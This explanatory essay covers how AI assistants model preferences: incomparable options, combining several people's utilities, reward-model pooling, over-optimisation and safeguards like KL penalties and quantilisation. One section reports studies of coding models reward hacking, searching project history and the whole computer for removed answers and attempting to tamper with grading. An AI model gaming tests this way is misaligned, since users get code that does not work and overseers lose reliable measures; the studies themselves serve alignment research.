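Law with the raise must therefore be better than philosophy, but the person denies this. Different numbers can't resolve the contradiction, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

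A person who can't rank two careers may simply not know which is better. Chang replies with the example of someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and thinks neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea might still not beat the coffee, and it is hard to see what fact the drinker could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee may fade before the drinker has savoured the tea, so Chang offers the example of two dresses seen side by side instead. This is a good reply for matters of taste, but nobody choosing a career knows what both would be like, so ignorance remains a plausible explanation there.

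The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several other explanations. John Broome and others think "better" is vague, like "bald", so it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career. Others think the careers are incomparable, meaning no positive value relation holds between them. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", which Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* treats as a fourth relation that can't be reduced to better, worse or equal.

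To show that such things can be comparable, Chang asks who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo. Imagine a series of sculptors starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ending with a terrible one. Mozart was clearly more creative than the terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that such a small difference between sculptors can't make one incomparable with Mozart if the other is comparable with him. If so, we can go back up the series one sculptor at a time and conclude that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. The argument resembles the heap paradox, which relies on the premise that removing a single grain never destroys a heap. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness in the same way, but someone who doubts her premise about small differences can still reject it.

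For Maya's assistant, the most important distinction is between ignorance and the other explanations. If the explanation is ignorance, more information might produce a complete ranking. If it is vagueness, incomparability or parity, complete information about both careers could still give the assistant no good reason to assign one a higher number.

### Representing gaps and cycles

One alternative is to give each option an interval, and to count one option as better than another only if its whole interval is higher. If careers in law and philosophy both have the interval 5 to 6, neither counts as better. But a $1,000 raise might shift the interval for law only slightly, to 5.04 to 6.06. This overlaps with the old interval, so law with the raise would not count as better than law without it.

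Using several sets of weights avoids this problem. Suppose someone scores careers on pay and on how interesting the work is, and would give pay between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight.

| Career | Pay | Interest | Total with 40% on pay | Total with 60% on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Law + $1,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 5.04 | 6.06 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 8 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

One career counts as better only if it scores higher under every weighting in the range. Law with the raise then ranks above law without it, but neither ranks above or below philosophy. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Someone still has to choose the range of weights. If the weight on pay could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, a fascinating career could never rank above a dull one that paid a dollar more.

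Partial orders don't allow cycles of preference, and Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal can contain one. But a person can easily end up with a cycle by following a simple rule. If Maya compares three flats two at a time and picks whichever is better on most of three criteria, she may prefer flat A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | best | middle | worst |
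| F | worst | best | middle |
| G | middle | worst | best |

F beats E on commute and quiet, G beats F on rent and quiet, and E beats G on rent and commute. A single score can't represent this, but a model that scores pairs can. For example, it could give each flat two coordinates and use

s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, P(x over y) = logistic( s(x, y) ).

Swapping x and y reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If the three flats are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each is chosen over one of the others 70 per cent of the time and rejected in favour of the other just as often.

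Such a model can predict Maya's choices but can't identify a best flat. The assistant could pick one of the three at random, which would guarantee that, on average, she would prefer no flat to its choice more than half the time. But that guarantee doesn't help Maya choose a home, and her preferences may form a cycle only because her rule ignores how large the differences between flats are. The assistant should show her the cycle and ask how large those differences are before it relies on her answers.

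### Does having to choose fill the gaps?

People have to choose something, so a common reply is to call whatever they choose their preference. This removes the gap between options they could not rank, but it can fail to produce a utility function. In the career example, suppose someone picks law over philosophy on one occasion and philosophy over law with the raise on another. They also prefer law with the raise to law without it. If every pick reveals a preference, these three preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent.

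A better version of the reply is that gaps in preferences, like preference reversals, leave people open to a money pump, a series of choices that each seem reasonable but together leave them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a musician who swaps her career for a slightly worse one in law because neither seems better. She then swaps that for a slightly worse career in music for the same reason, and finally pays to return to her original career.

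*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Thornley and Petersen on agents that avoid this trap without filling the gaps in their preferences. These agents refuse any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. The musician gave up her original music career, so she would refuse the worse one. An agent needs a memory of its past choices to follow this rule. Chang gives a different answer for people, that committing to one of two options on a par can create a new reason to stick with it.

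Gaps also make it harder to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare, one action leads to law with a raise if a coin lands heads and philosophy with a raise if it lands tails. Another leads to philosophy on heads and law on tails, without a raise. Whichever way the coin lands, neither action gives a better result than the other. Yet both actions give an even chance of each career, and only the first adds a raise. The first action also has a higher average score under every weighting in the range, so it ranks above the second. A partial order can therefore guide a choice even when comparing the results for each side of the coin can't.

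An agent has to act, but it doesn't need a complete ranking to act sensibly. Filling the gaps in a ranking can also do harm. If an assistant scored law 5.6 and philosophy 5.5, it would steer every undecided student towards law. It could instead explain what each career offers and let the student decide.

### The values behind preferences

A survey by Smart and colleagues, published in August 2026, suggests that alignment researchers rarely discuss what they mean by values. Of the 94 papers they read, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, yet 90 per cent treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent, and only 9 per cent based values on principles.

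The finding about measurement is more reliable than the one about definitions. Pairs of readers agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, and 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.54 and 0.22. The sample is also skewed towards preferences, because Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, including the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, and selected from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited them.

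*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that treating preferences as basic is a mistake, because people construct them from reasons and values. It proposes modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters. They then weigh these evaluations against one another as far as they can, which may leave some comparisons unresolved. Finally, they decide. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a richer country without political freedom might have clear views on both freedom and security, but no settled way to trade one for the other.

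The evaluations themselves can be complicated. To judge whether an action was helpful, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it, which no simple feature of the action reveals. The paper suggests that language models could supply a rough understanding of concepts like helpfulness within a more structured model of how people decide.

This is probably closer to how people think than a single utility function, and it could explain why a preference changes when the circumstances do. But it has more parts to estimate, and the paper acknowledges that people's decisions may not contain enough information to estimate them. Asking people for their reasons should help, since participants in the rental-home experiments reported their weights fairly accurately.

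The paper accepts that a utility function may still represent people's preferences well enough within a narrow task, where they are usually willing to trade their values against one another. That seems reasonable for Maya's choice between rent and commuting time, but less so for a choice between careers.

The proposal for a general-purpose assistant is different because adding up rewards across tasks gives the assistant a bad incentive. Suppose it earns 10 for finding Maya a restaurant and 2 for finding her a flat. It can increase its total by persuading her to ask about restaurants. The paper suggests giving such a system complete preferences within each sequence of tasks but none between different sequences, so that it has no reason to prefer one request to another. The paper says nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

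The paper proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles instead of with anyone's preferences. A standard for good assistants could forbid Maya's assistant from hiding cheaper listings, even if hiding them would make her more satisfied with an expensive flat. The assistant would still need to estimate how she weighs rent against commuting, because the standard would not determine which flat suits her. The people affected would also have to agree on the standard, and landlords and tenants may want different things from an assistant that chooses flats.

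## Can the utilities of different people be put on one scale?

Suppose Maya decides to share a flat with her friend Ben. Both have answered the assistant's lottery questions, and the assistant has put each person's worst flat at 0 and best flat at 1.

| Flat | Maya | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the assistant adds up the utilities, A and B tie. But people's answers about lotteries don't fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale, so the assistant could just as well have doubled Ben's scores to 2 for A, 0.4 for C and 0 for B. The totals would then be 2 for A, 1.1 for C and 1 for B, and A would win. If it halved Ben's original scores instead, B would win with 1, against 0.8 for C and 0.5 for A.

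The choices Ben makes on his own can't show which scale is right, because every scale represents the same preferences. He prefers A to C and C to B, and he finds C exactly as good as a 0.2 chance of A and a 0.8 chance of B. The same is true for Maya. The assistant could know everything each of them would choose alone and still not know which flat gives them more total utility.

### Inscrutable minds

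*The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes Jevons making this argument in 1871. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but that nobody could discover the difference if it were more sensitive to everything in the same ratio. People weigh each motive only against other motives in the same mind, so the factor cancels. Jevons concluded that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". He thought economists didn't need to compare sensitivity between people, because they only had to explain what each person does. An assistant that has to pick one flat for two people can't avoid such comparisons so easily.

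In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins denied that comparisons of utility between people have any scientific status. On this view, an economist who recommends taxing the rich to help the poor must add an ethical judgement that economics doesn't supply. Robbins didn't want people to stop making such judgements, and in his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

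One reply is that people compare each other's feelings all the time. Levy and Peart point out that the economist Philip Wicksteed shared Jevons's doubts about the science, yet the people in Wicksteed's own theory make these comparisons without difficulty. Edgeworth even put sympathy into a formula. A sympathetic person maximises

own utility + λ × the other person's utility,

where λ measures the strength of the sympathy. If Maya gave up something she wanted for Ben's sake, the assistant could use her choice to estimate λ. But a λ of 0.5 when Ben's scale runs from 0 to 1 is the same as a λ of 0.25 when it runs from 0 to 2. Her choices can't show whether she cares a little about a strong preference of Ben's or a lot about a mild one. Her opinion of how much Ben minds commuting is still worth having, since she has seen him after a bad journey.

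Another reply is that people have similar bodies. If Ben felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Maya, we would expect to find some difference in their nervous systems. Similar pain curves don't rule out Jevons's factor, because two people's pain could rise with the same power of an electric current and still differ by a constant multiple. But shared biology makes equal sensitivity a reasonable first guess, at least for pain. It helps less with preferences that involve no particular feeling, such as wanting to live near the office.

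These replies seem strong enough to show that a broken leg is worse for Ben than a slow lift is for Maya, but they aren't precise enough to break the tie between flats A and B.

### Rules for a common scale

The assistant could adopt a rule that puts everyone on the same scale. Range normalisation, which it used above, gives everyone the same distance between best and worst. Variance normalisation gives everyone's scores the same spread around their average. A third rule makes each person's scores add up to the same total. With each person's worst flat at 0, the three rules give these sums:

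| Rule | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same range | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Same variance | 2.31 | 2.13 | 2.39 |
| Same total | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The first rule produces a tie, the second picks B and the third picks A.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) describes the assumption that everyone's utilities span 0 to 1 as mild. It is mathematically mild, but it gives someone who hardly cares the same influence as someone who cares enormously. For example, Ben might dread the stairs to flat B because of a bad knee, while Maya only likes its kitchen. The rule also makes the result depend on flats that nobody would choose. Suppose flat D becomes available, and Ben rates it −1 on his present scale while Maya rates it 0.5. Rescaling Ben's utilities to span 0 to 1 again raises B to 0.5 for him and leaves A at 1, so B now beats A by 1.5 to 1.

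Under variance normalisation, B wins because of the two friends' scores for C. Ben's score is closer to an end of his scale than Maya's is to an end of hers, so his scores are more spread out and the rule shrinks them slightly. Making the totals equal penalises Maya for finding C acceptable. No measurement could show which rule is right, because the choice depends on how much influence each person should have, not on what Maya or Ben feels.

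Money isn't a neutral unit either. If Ben would pay an extra 400 a month to live in A instead of B, and Maya would pay an extra 200 to live in B instead of A, then A is worth more to them in total when measured in money. But if Ben earns three times as much as Maya, 400 may matter less to him than 200 does to her.

Multiplying the utilities avoids the problem of units, but the result then depends on where each person's zero is set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this rule, called Nash welfare, as favouring broad approval over polarising outcomes. It picks C, whose product is 0.14, because the products for A and B are both 0. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles every product, so C still wins. Adding 1 to each of Ben's utilities is just as arbitrary, but it changes the products to 0 for A, 0.84 for C and 1 for B, so B wins.

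### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

In 1955 Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out its conditions and applies it to AI training. Each person's preferences between lotteries must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so must society's. Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. Society's utility then has to be a weighted sum,

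W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a constant.

The indifference condition means that W can depend only on people's utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and the toss's W must likewise be the average of the two outcomes' W values. Only a weighted sum does this for every possible toss. If W also treats everyone symmetrically, the weights are equal.

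But equal weights are meaningful only after someone has fixed the scale of each person's utilities. Doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight leaves W the same, so the theorem doesn't determine whether A or B is better for the two friends. W also adds up utilities based on lottery choices, so any dislike Maya has of gambling would count in C's favour.

Some people also reject the conditions on society's preferences. A and B are tied at 1, so a coin toss between them is also worth 1, but many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to give Ben his favourite.

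### Impossibility results for groups

An assistant that did not compare different people's utilities would have only their rankings. Suppose three flatmates rank the flats B–C–A, C–A–B and A–B–C. A majority prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B, which is the same kind of cycle Maya's preferences formed when she compared flats on three criteria.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule, including majority voting, can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. The group must follow any unanimous preference, its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may always get their way. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, notes that the theorem relies partly on treating people's preferences as incomparable, so it may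 not apply to AI systems. A system that compares preferences on a common scale avoids the theorem, but someone has to justify the choice of scale.

Even with a common scale, some impossibility theorems remain. Eckersley describes theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about decisions that affect who will exist. It seems no worse to add people whose lives are worth living while making everyone else better off. It also seems that sharing welfare equally can make up for a loss to the best-off. Combined with the principle that an equal population is better when everyone in it is happier, these ideas imply that some vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one, which many people can't accept.

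Eckersley therefore suggests that systems making such decisions should leave some comparisons open. At least two comparisons in the cycle must stay open, because if a system accepted all but one, transitivity would settle the last.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

Developers who train AI systems on comparisons usually fit one reward model to many raters' answers, as if a single person had given them all. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that influences the answers but isn't given to the model, such as who the rater was. They prove that when there is hidden context, the model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average win rate against the other options.

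Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the rewards fit the pooled answers as well as possible, each option must satisfy

average over z of logistic( r(y) − r(z) ) = Borda count of y.

If the two sides differed, raising or lowering r(y) would improve the fit. The left side increases with r(y), so options with higher Borda counts get higher rewards.

Suppose ten renters compare three summaries of a listing, and each always picks the one they prefer. The third summary is a slightly clumsier copy of the second.

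| Summary | Utility for six renters | Utility for four renters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 60% |
| Detailed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 70% |
| Clumsy copy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 20% |

The brief summary has the highest average utility, and 60 per cent of renters prefer it to either of the others. But the reward model scores the detailed summary about 0.3 higher and predicts that 58 per cent of renters would choose it over the brief one, when only 40 per cent would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail in this way in general, because it can fail to select an option that beats every other head to head.

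The clumsy copy causes the error because the detailed summary gets credit for beating a worse version of itself. Without the copy, the brief summary would win by 60 per cent to 40. Halpern and colleagues think this matters especially for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone has to decide what counts as close.

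Borda count also rewards lying. If the six renters claimed to prefer the clumsy copy to the detailed summary, the detailed one would fall to 40 per cent, the copy would rise to 50, and their favourite would win with 60.

Pooling raters in this way also puts people on one scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it effectively replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's rank for that person, so the strength of a preference is largely lost. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80 per cent who don't need it and raises it by 20 for each of the others. Including it raises average utility by 3.2, but the reward model learns to score answers higher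 without it. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooling does less harm when people's differences resemble random noise. If each person's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option, Borda count and average utility give the same ranking. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

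Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one, which can at least reveal disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the figure to 13 per cent and made the model only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

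### How much average utility is lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the noisy-choice model with the same consistency, β (one divided by the noise). These assumptions put people on a common scale before the analysis starts. If Maya's colleague chooses more consistently than she does, the colleague counts as caring more under this model.

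Even so, when each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Suppose about 2.5 per cent of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always picks its favourite, while the majority hardly cares and chooses almost at random, so every comparison comes out very close to 50–50. The data give no sign that the minority's favourite provides 2.5 times as much average utility as any other answer.

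Training on a single reward model does worse than this limit. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. Nash learning, which uses no reward model, reaches the minimum. It searches for a mix of answers that, on average, wins at least half its comparisons against any other mix. In the example with three summaries, it would always choose the brief one.

Gölz and colleagues also found that the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with β when the system has to stay close to its original behaviour. This can happen if most comparisons involve an answer that the system hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the answers the system has to choose between. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) showed that this mismatch between the answers people compare and the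 answers the system gives causes the exponential growth. When people compare the kind of answers the original model gives, ordinary training comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of that kind, without changing the training method.

Asking each person more than one question would also help. According to Halpern and colleagues, researchers who ask for only one comparison per person can't tell an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify how preferences vary across the population, if those preferences meet certain structural conditions.

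### Giving people different answers

Although Maya and Ben have to share a flat, they can each get their own summary, and then the assistant doesn't need to weigh Ben's utility against Maya's. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while one that gives each type of user the answer they prefer achieves 1.

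Their method learns a policy for many groups at once, even if the groups overlap, and compares the result for each group with the best single policy for that group. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 with Nash learning. The method still averages utilities within each group, so it works best when a group's members share a favourite.

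Other methods try to model each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each rater's reward as a weighted mix of components that all raters share, so the system learns only a few weights per person. The personal models can then serve as members of a simulated jury. But *Personalized RewardBench* found that current reward models do not predict individual users' preferences well.

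A system can also predict a population's overall choices accurately while getting each group within it wrong. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two groups would still correctly predict that half of all people choose A. They therefore separate three aims that researchers often conflate: covering the range of views people hold, following a particular view on request, and matching how common each view is.

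People can want different things even when they use the same words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few meant unpopular views. Classifying such answers takes judgement, and two people who did it independently agreed only moderately.

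Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found open disagreement about how human-like an AI system should be and about its guardrails, the limits on what it will do. A company could let each user choose how human-like the system sounds, but it can't let each user choose the guardrails, because an answer that helps one user commit fraud harms someone else. The company has to decide how much the victim's loss counts against what the user wants.

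## What happens when a machine acts on a wrong estimate?

Whatever method Maya's assistant uses to estimate utility, some of its numbers will be wrong. Many errors are harmless because they leave the flats in the right order. If the assistant scores every flat 10 points too high, for example, it still picks the same one. Small errors can change its pick but can't make it much worse. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the flat with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the assistant can overrate its pick by at most ε and underrate the best flat by at most ε.

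This guarantee requires a limit on the error for every option, but tests of reward models usually measure the average error. If the average error is ε, the error on an option that makes up a share p of the test data can be as large as ε/p. An option that appears once in a thousand test cases can therefore have an error a thousand times the average.

Most wrong reward functions can cause harm if a machine optimises them hard enough. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call two rewards "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. They found that, apart from trivial cases, this requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order (described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

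### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose ten flats are each worth exactly 10 to Maya, and the assistant's estimate of each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The estimates are right on average, but the assistant picks the flat with the highest estimate. That estimate is 11 unless all ten estimates are 9, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the assistant almost always overrates the flat it picks. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the "optimizer's curse".

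Better statistical practice doesn't necessarily prevent overestimates of a policy's benefits. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show that when analysts use a model to evaluate the policy it recommends, the promised benefits can be large and spurious. This can happen even if the model is accurate, the data come from random assignment, and the analysts evaluate the policy on a separate part of the data.

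When the options differ in value, errors also lead to worse choices. Suppose the utilities of flats follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the assistant's errors follow another with the same average and spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

expected true utility = estimate × Var(utility) / [Var(utility) + Var(error)].

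Here the fraction is one half, so a flat with an estimate of 4 is worth 2 on average. The true utility of the assistant's pick still rises as it searches more listings, but half as fast as the estimate.

Now suppose one listing in every thousand is a fraud that the assistant scores at 10 but is worth −5 to Maya. The last column shows how much the assistant's pick is then worth to her on average.

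| Listings searched | Estimate, no frauds | True utility, no frauds | True utility, with frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

The frauds raise the assistant's average error only from 0.80 to 0.81, so a test on randomly chosen listings would hardly detect them. But a search through 1,000 listings has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one fraud, and the assistant will pick a fraud whenever it finds one. Low error on the test data therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice.

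Training a language model has a similar effect, because it changes which answers the reward model has to score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "policy-induced distribution shift". The reward model learns from comparisons of the original model's answers, but training then makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the reward model overrates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model from time to time, with more weight on the comparisons most relevant to what the language model now writes. This improved summaries and chatbot answers in experiments. But reweighting can't help much with kinds of answers that hardly appear in the original comparisons.

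### When the objective leaves something out

The function that the assistant fitted to Maya's three flats had no term for daylight. Dark flats tend to be cheaper, so an assistant that searches hard for low rents will find a lot of basements, even though the function itself doesn't favor dark flats.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this problem, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and a machine maximises a function of only some of them. In the paper's example, a system recommends content to users, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the values can't add up to more than 100. The designers find the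 first two easier to measure, so they tell the system to maximise those.

Suppose the system starts with little revenue or engagement, and that no attribute can fall below 0.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximises | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

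At first the system improves things, because revenue and engagement are low and can be raised with little loss of diversity or well-being. Later it gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for small gains in revenue and engagement, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the loss has no upper limit. The person must always want more of every attribute, and all the attributes must compete for limited resources. For any given level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. (Formally, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns on every attribute are a typical reason for this condition to hold. At least one attribute omitted from the machine's objective must also be able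 to fall low enough, and the machine must keep optimising the same objective as far as it can.

These conditions don't fit a search through existing listings very well, because the assistant can do no worse on daylight than choose the darkest flat on the market. The theorem is more worrying for a system that designs flats, because it could keep shrinking the windows to save money.

The paper also gives two ways to avoid the loss. The machine can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the objective. In the example, the designers would start with revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to improve, and stop or change the objective once all four attributes reached 5. This works if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and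 doesn't waste resources. If the system might destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### How the true score rises and falls

To find out how far a language model can safely optimise a reward model, researchers need to know the true quality of its answers. Asking people to judge enough answers was too expensive for Gao and colleagues, so in 2022 they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked the results with the gold one.

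The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original. When the system wrote n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β ln d).

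If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 22,000 gives a gold score of 0.75, the same as keeping the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

More data and larger reward models both raised the gold score the system could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were hardly better than chance. But the gold model was only a model of what people like, and unlike people, it always ranked the same pair the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak would be with real users.

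Aouad and colleagues recently worked out how the best amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, the largest possible improvement over the original policy is roughly proportional to

√min(K, ln M),

where K is the divergence the designers allow. Once K exceeds about ln M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors. The theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a bell curve, which is a big simplification. But the square-root pattern also fitted experiments in which a model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons.

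The formula implies that the largest possible improvement grows very slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 35 per cent, and doubling it from its level at 1,000 would take a trillion comparisons.

### Reward exploitation in recent models

Models can also exploit the automatic tests that developers use to train them on programming, because a program can pass the tests without doing what the user wants. "Reward hacking" is the usual name for getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

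In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment from which the researchers had removed the answers. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway. The models looked for the official fix in the project's history, then in the version-control system's data files, and finally across the whole computer. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned the habit during training in environments where such searches had worked.

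Other tests found much less of this behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested somewhat older models, reports exploitation rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. Two of the models completed more than 86 per cent of the tasks without ever exploiting the reward. *OWE-Bench* (2026) found attempts to exploit the reward in 38 of 2,912 long engineering trials, or 1.3 per cent. Only eight of those attempts earned any reward, and no attempt to tamper with the grading raised a score.

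These figures are hard to compare because the benchmarks use different tasks and define exploitation differently. Gui's results suggest that task difficulty affects the exploitation rate a good deal, since a model that can solve the problem needs a shortcut less. A low rate on tasks a model can easily solve is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave on harder ones.

### Ways of holding the machine back

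The most common protection is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With a penalty of strength β, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β). Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but the reward model scores it at 10, and the rest score 0. The bad answer's share rises from 0.1 to 96 per cent if β is 1, but only to 0.7 per cent if β is 5.

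But the penalty would do the same to an excellent answer that was just as rare and deserved its 10, so it limits how much the system can gain as well as how much it can lose. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the original policy, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

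A designer can also treat uncertain scores pessimistically, by training several reward models and using the lowest of their scores, or by lowering the score when they disagree. Suppose three models score an ordinary summary 5, 6 and 6, and a strange one 2, 3 and 13. The strange summary wins on average, 6 to 5.7, but loses 5 to 2 if only the lowest score counts. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimism and groups of models reduced the harm from over-optimisation.

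Training and running several models takes more computation, and pessimism makes a system reject unfamiliar options that are good. The method also relies on the models making different mistakes. If Maya's comparisons never involved daylight, every model trained on them could give a basement flat the same high score, and their agreement would make the assistant more confident in that score.

A designer can also limit the search. Instead of taking the listing with the highest score, the assistant could pick at random from the top tenth, a method known as quantilisation. This makes any kind of listing at most ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from all the listings, so the chance of picking a fraud can't exceed 1 in 100. With the same numbers as before, Maya would get an average utility of about 1.2, compared with −2.3 when the assistant takes the highest-scoring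 of 1,000 listings. If there were no frauds, she would still get only about 1.2, while taking the highest-scoring listing would give her 2.3.

### Assistance games

All these methods make the machine more cautious without telling it anything new about what Maya wants. It could ask her. In an assistance game, a machine and a person act together to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Both want to maximise the expected value of

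R(s₀, a₀, b₀; θ) + γR(s₁, a₁, b₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, b₂; θ) + …,

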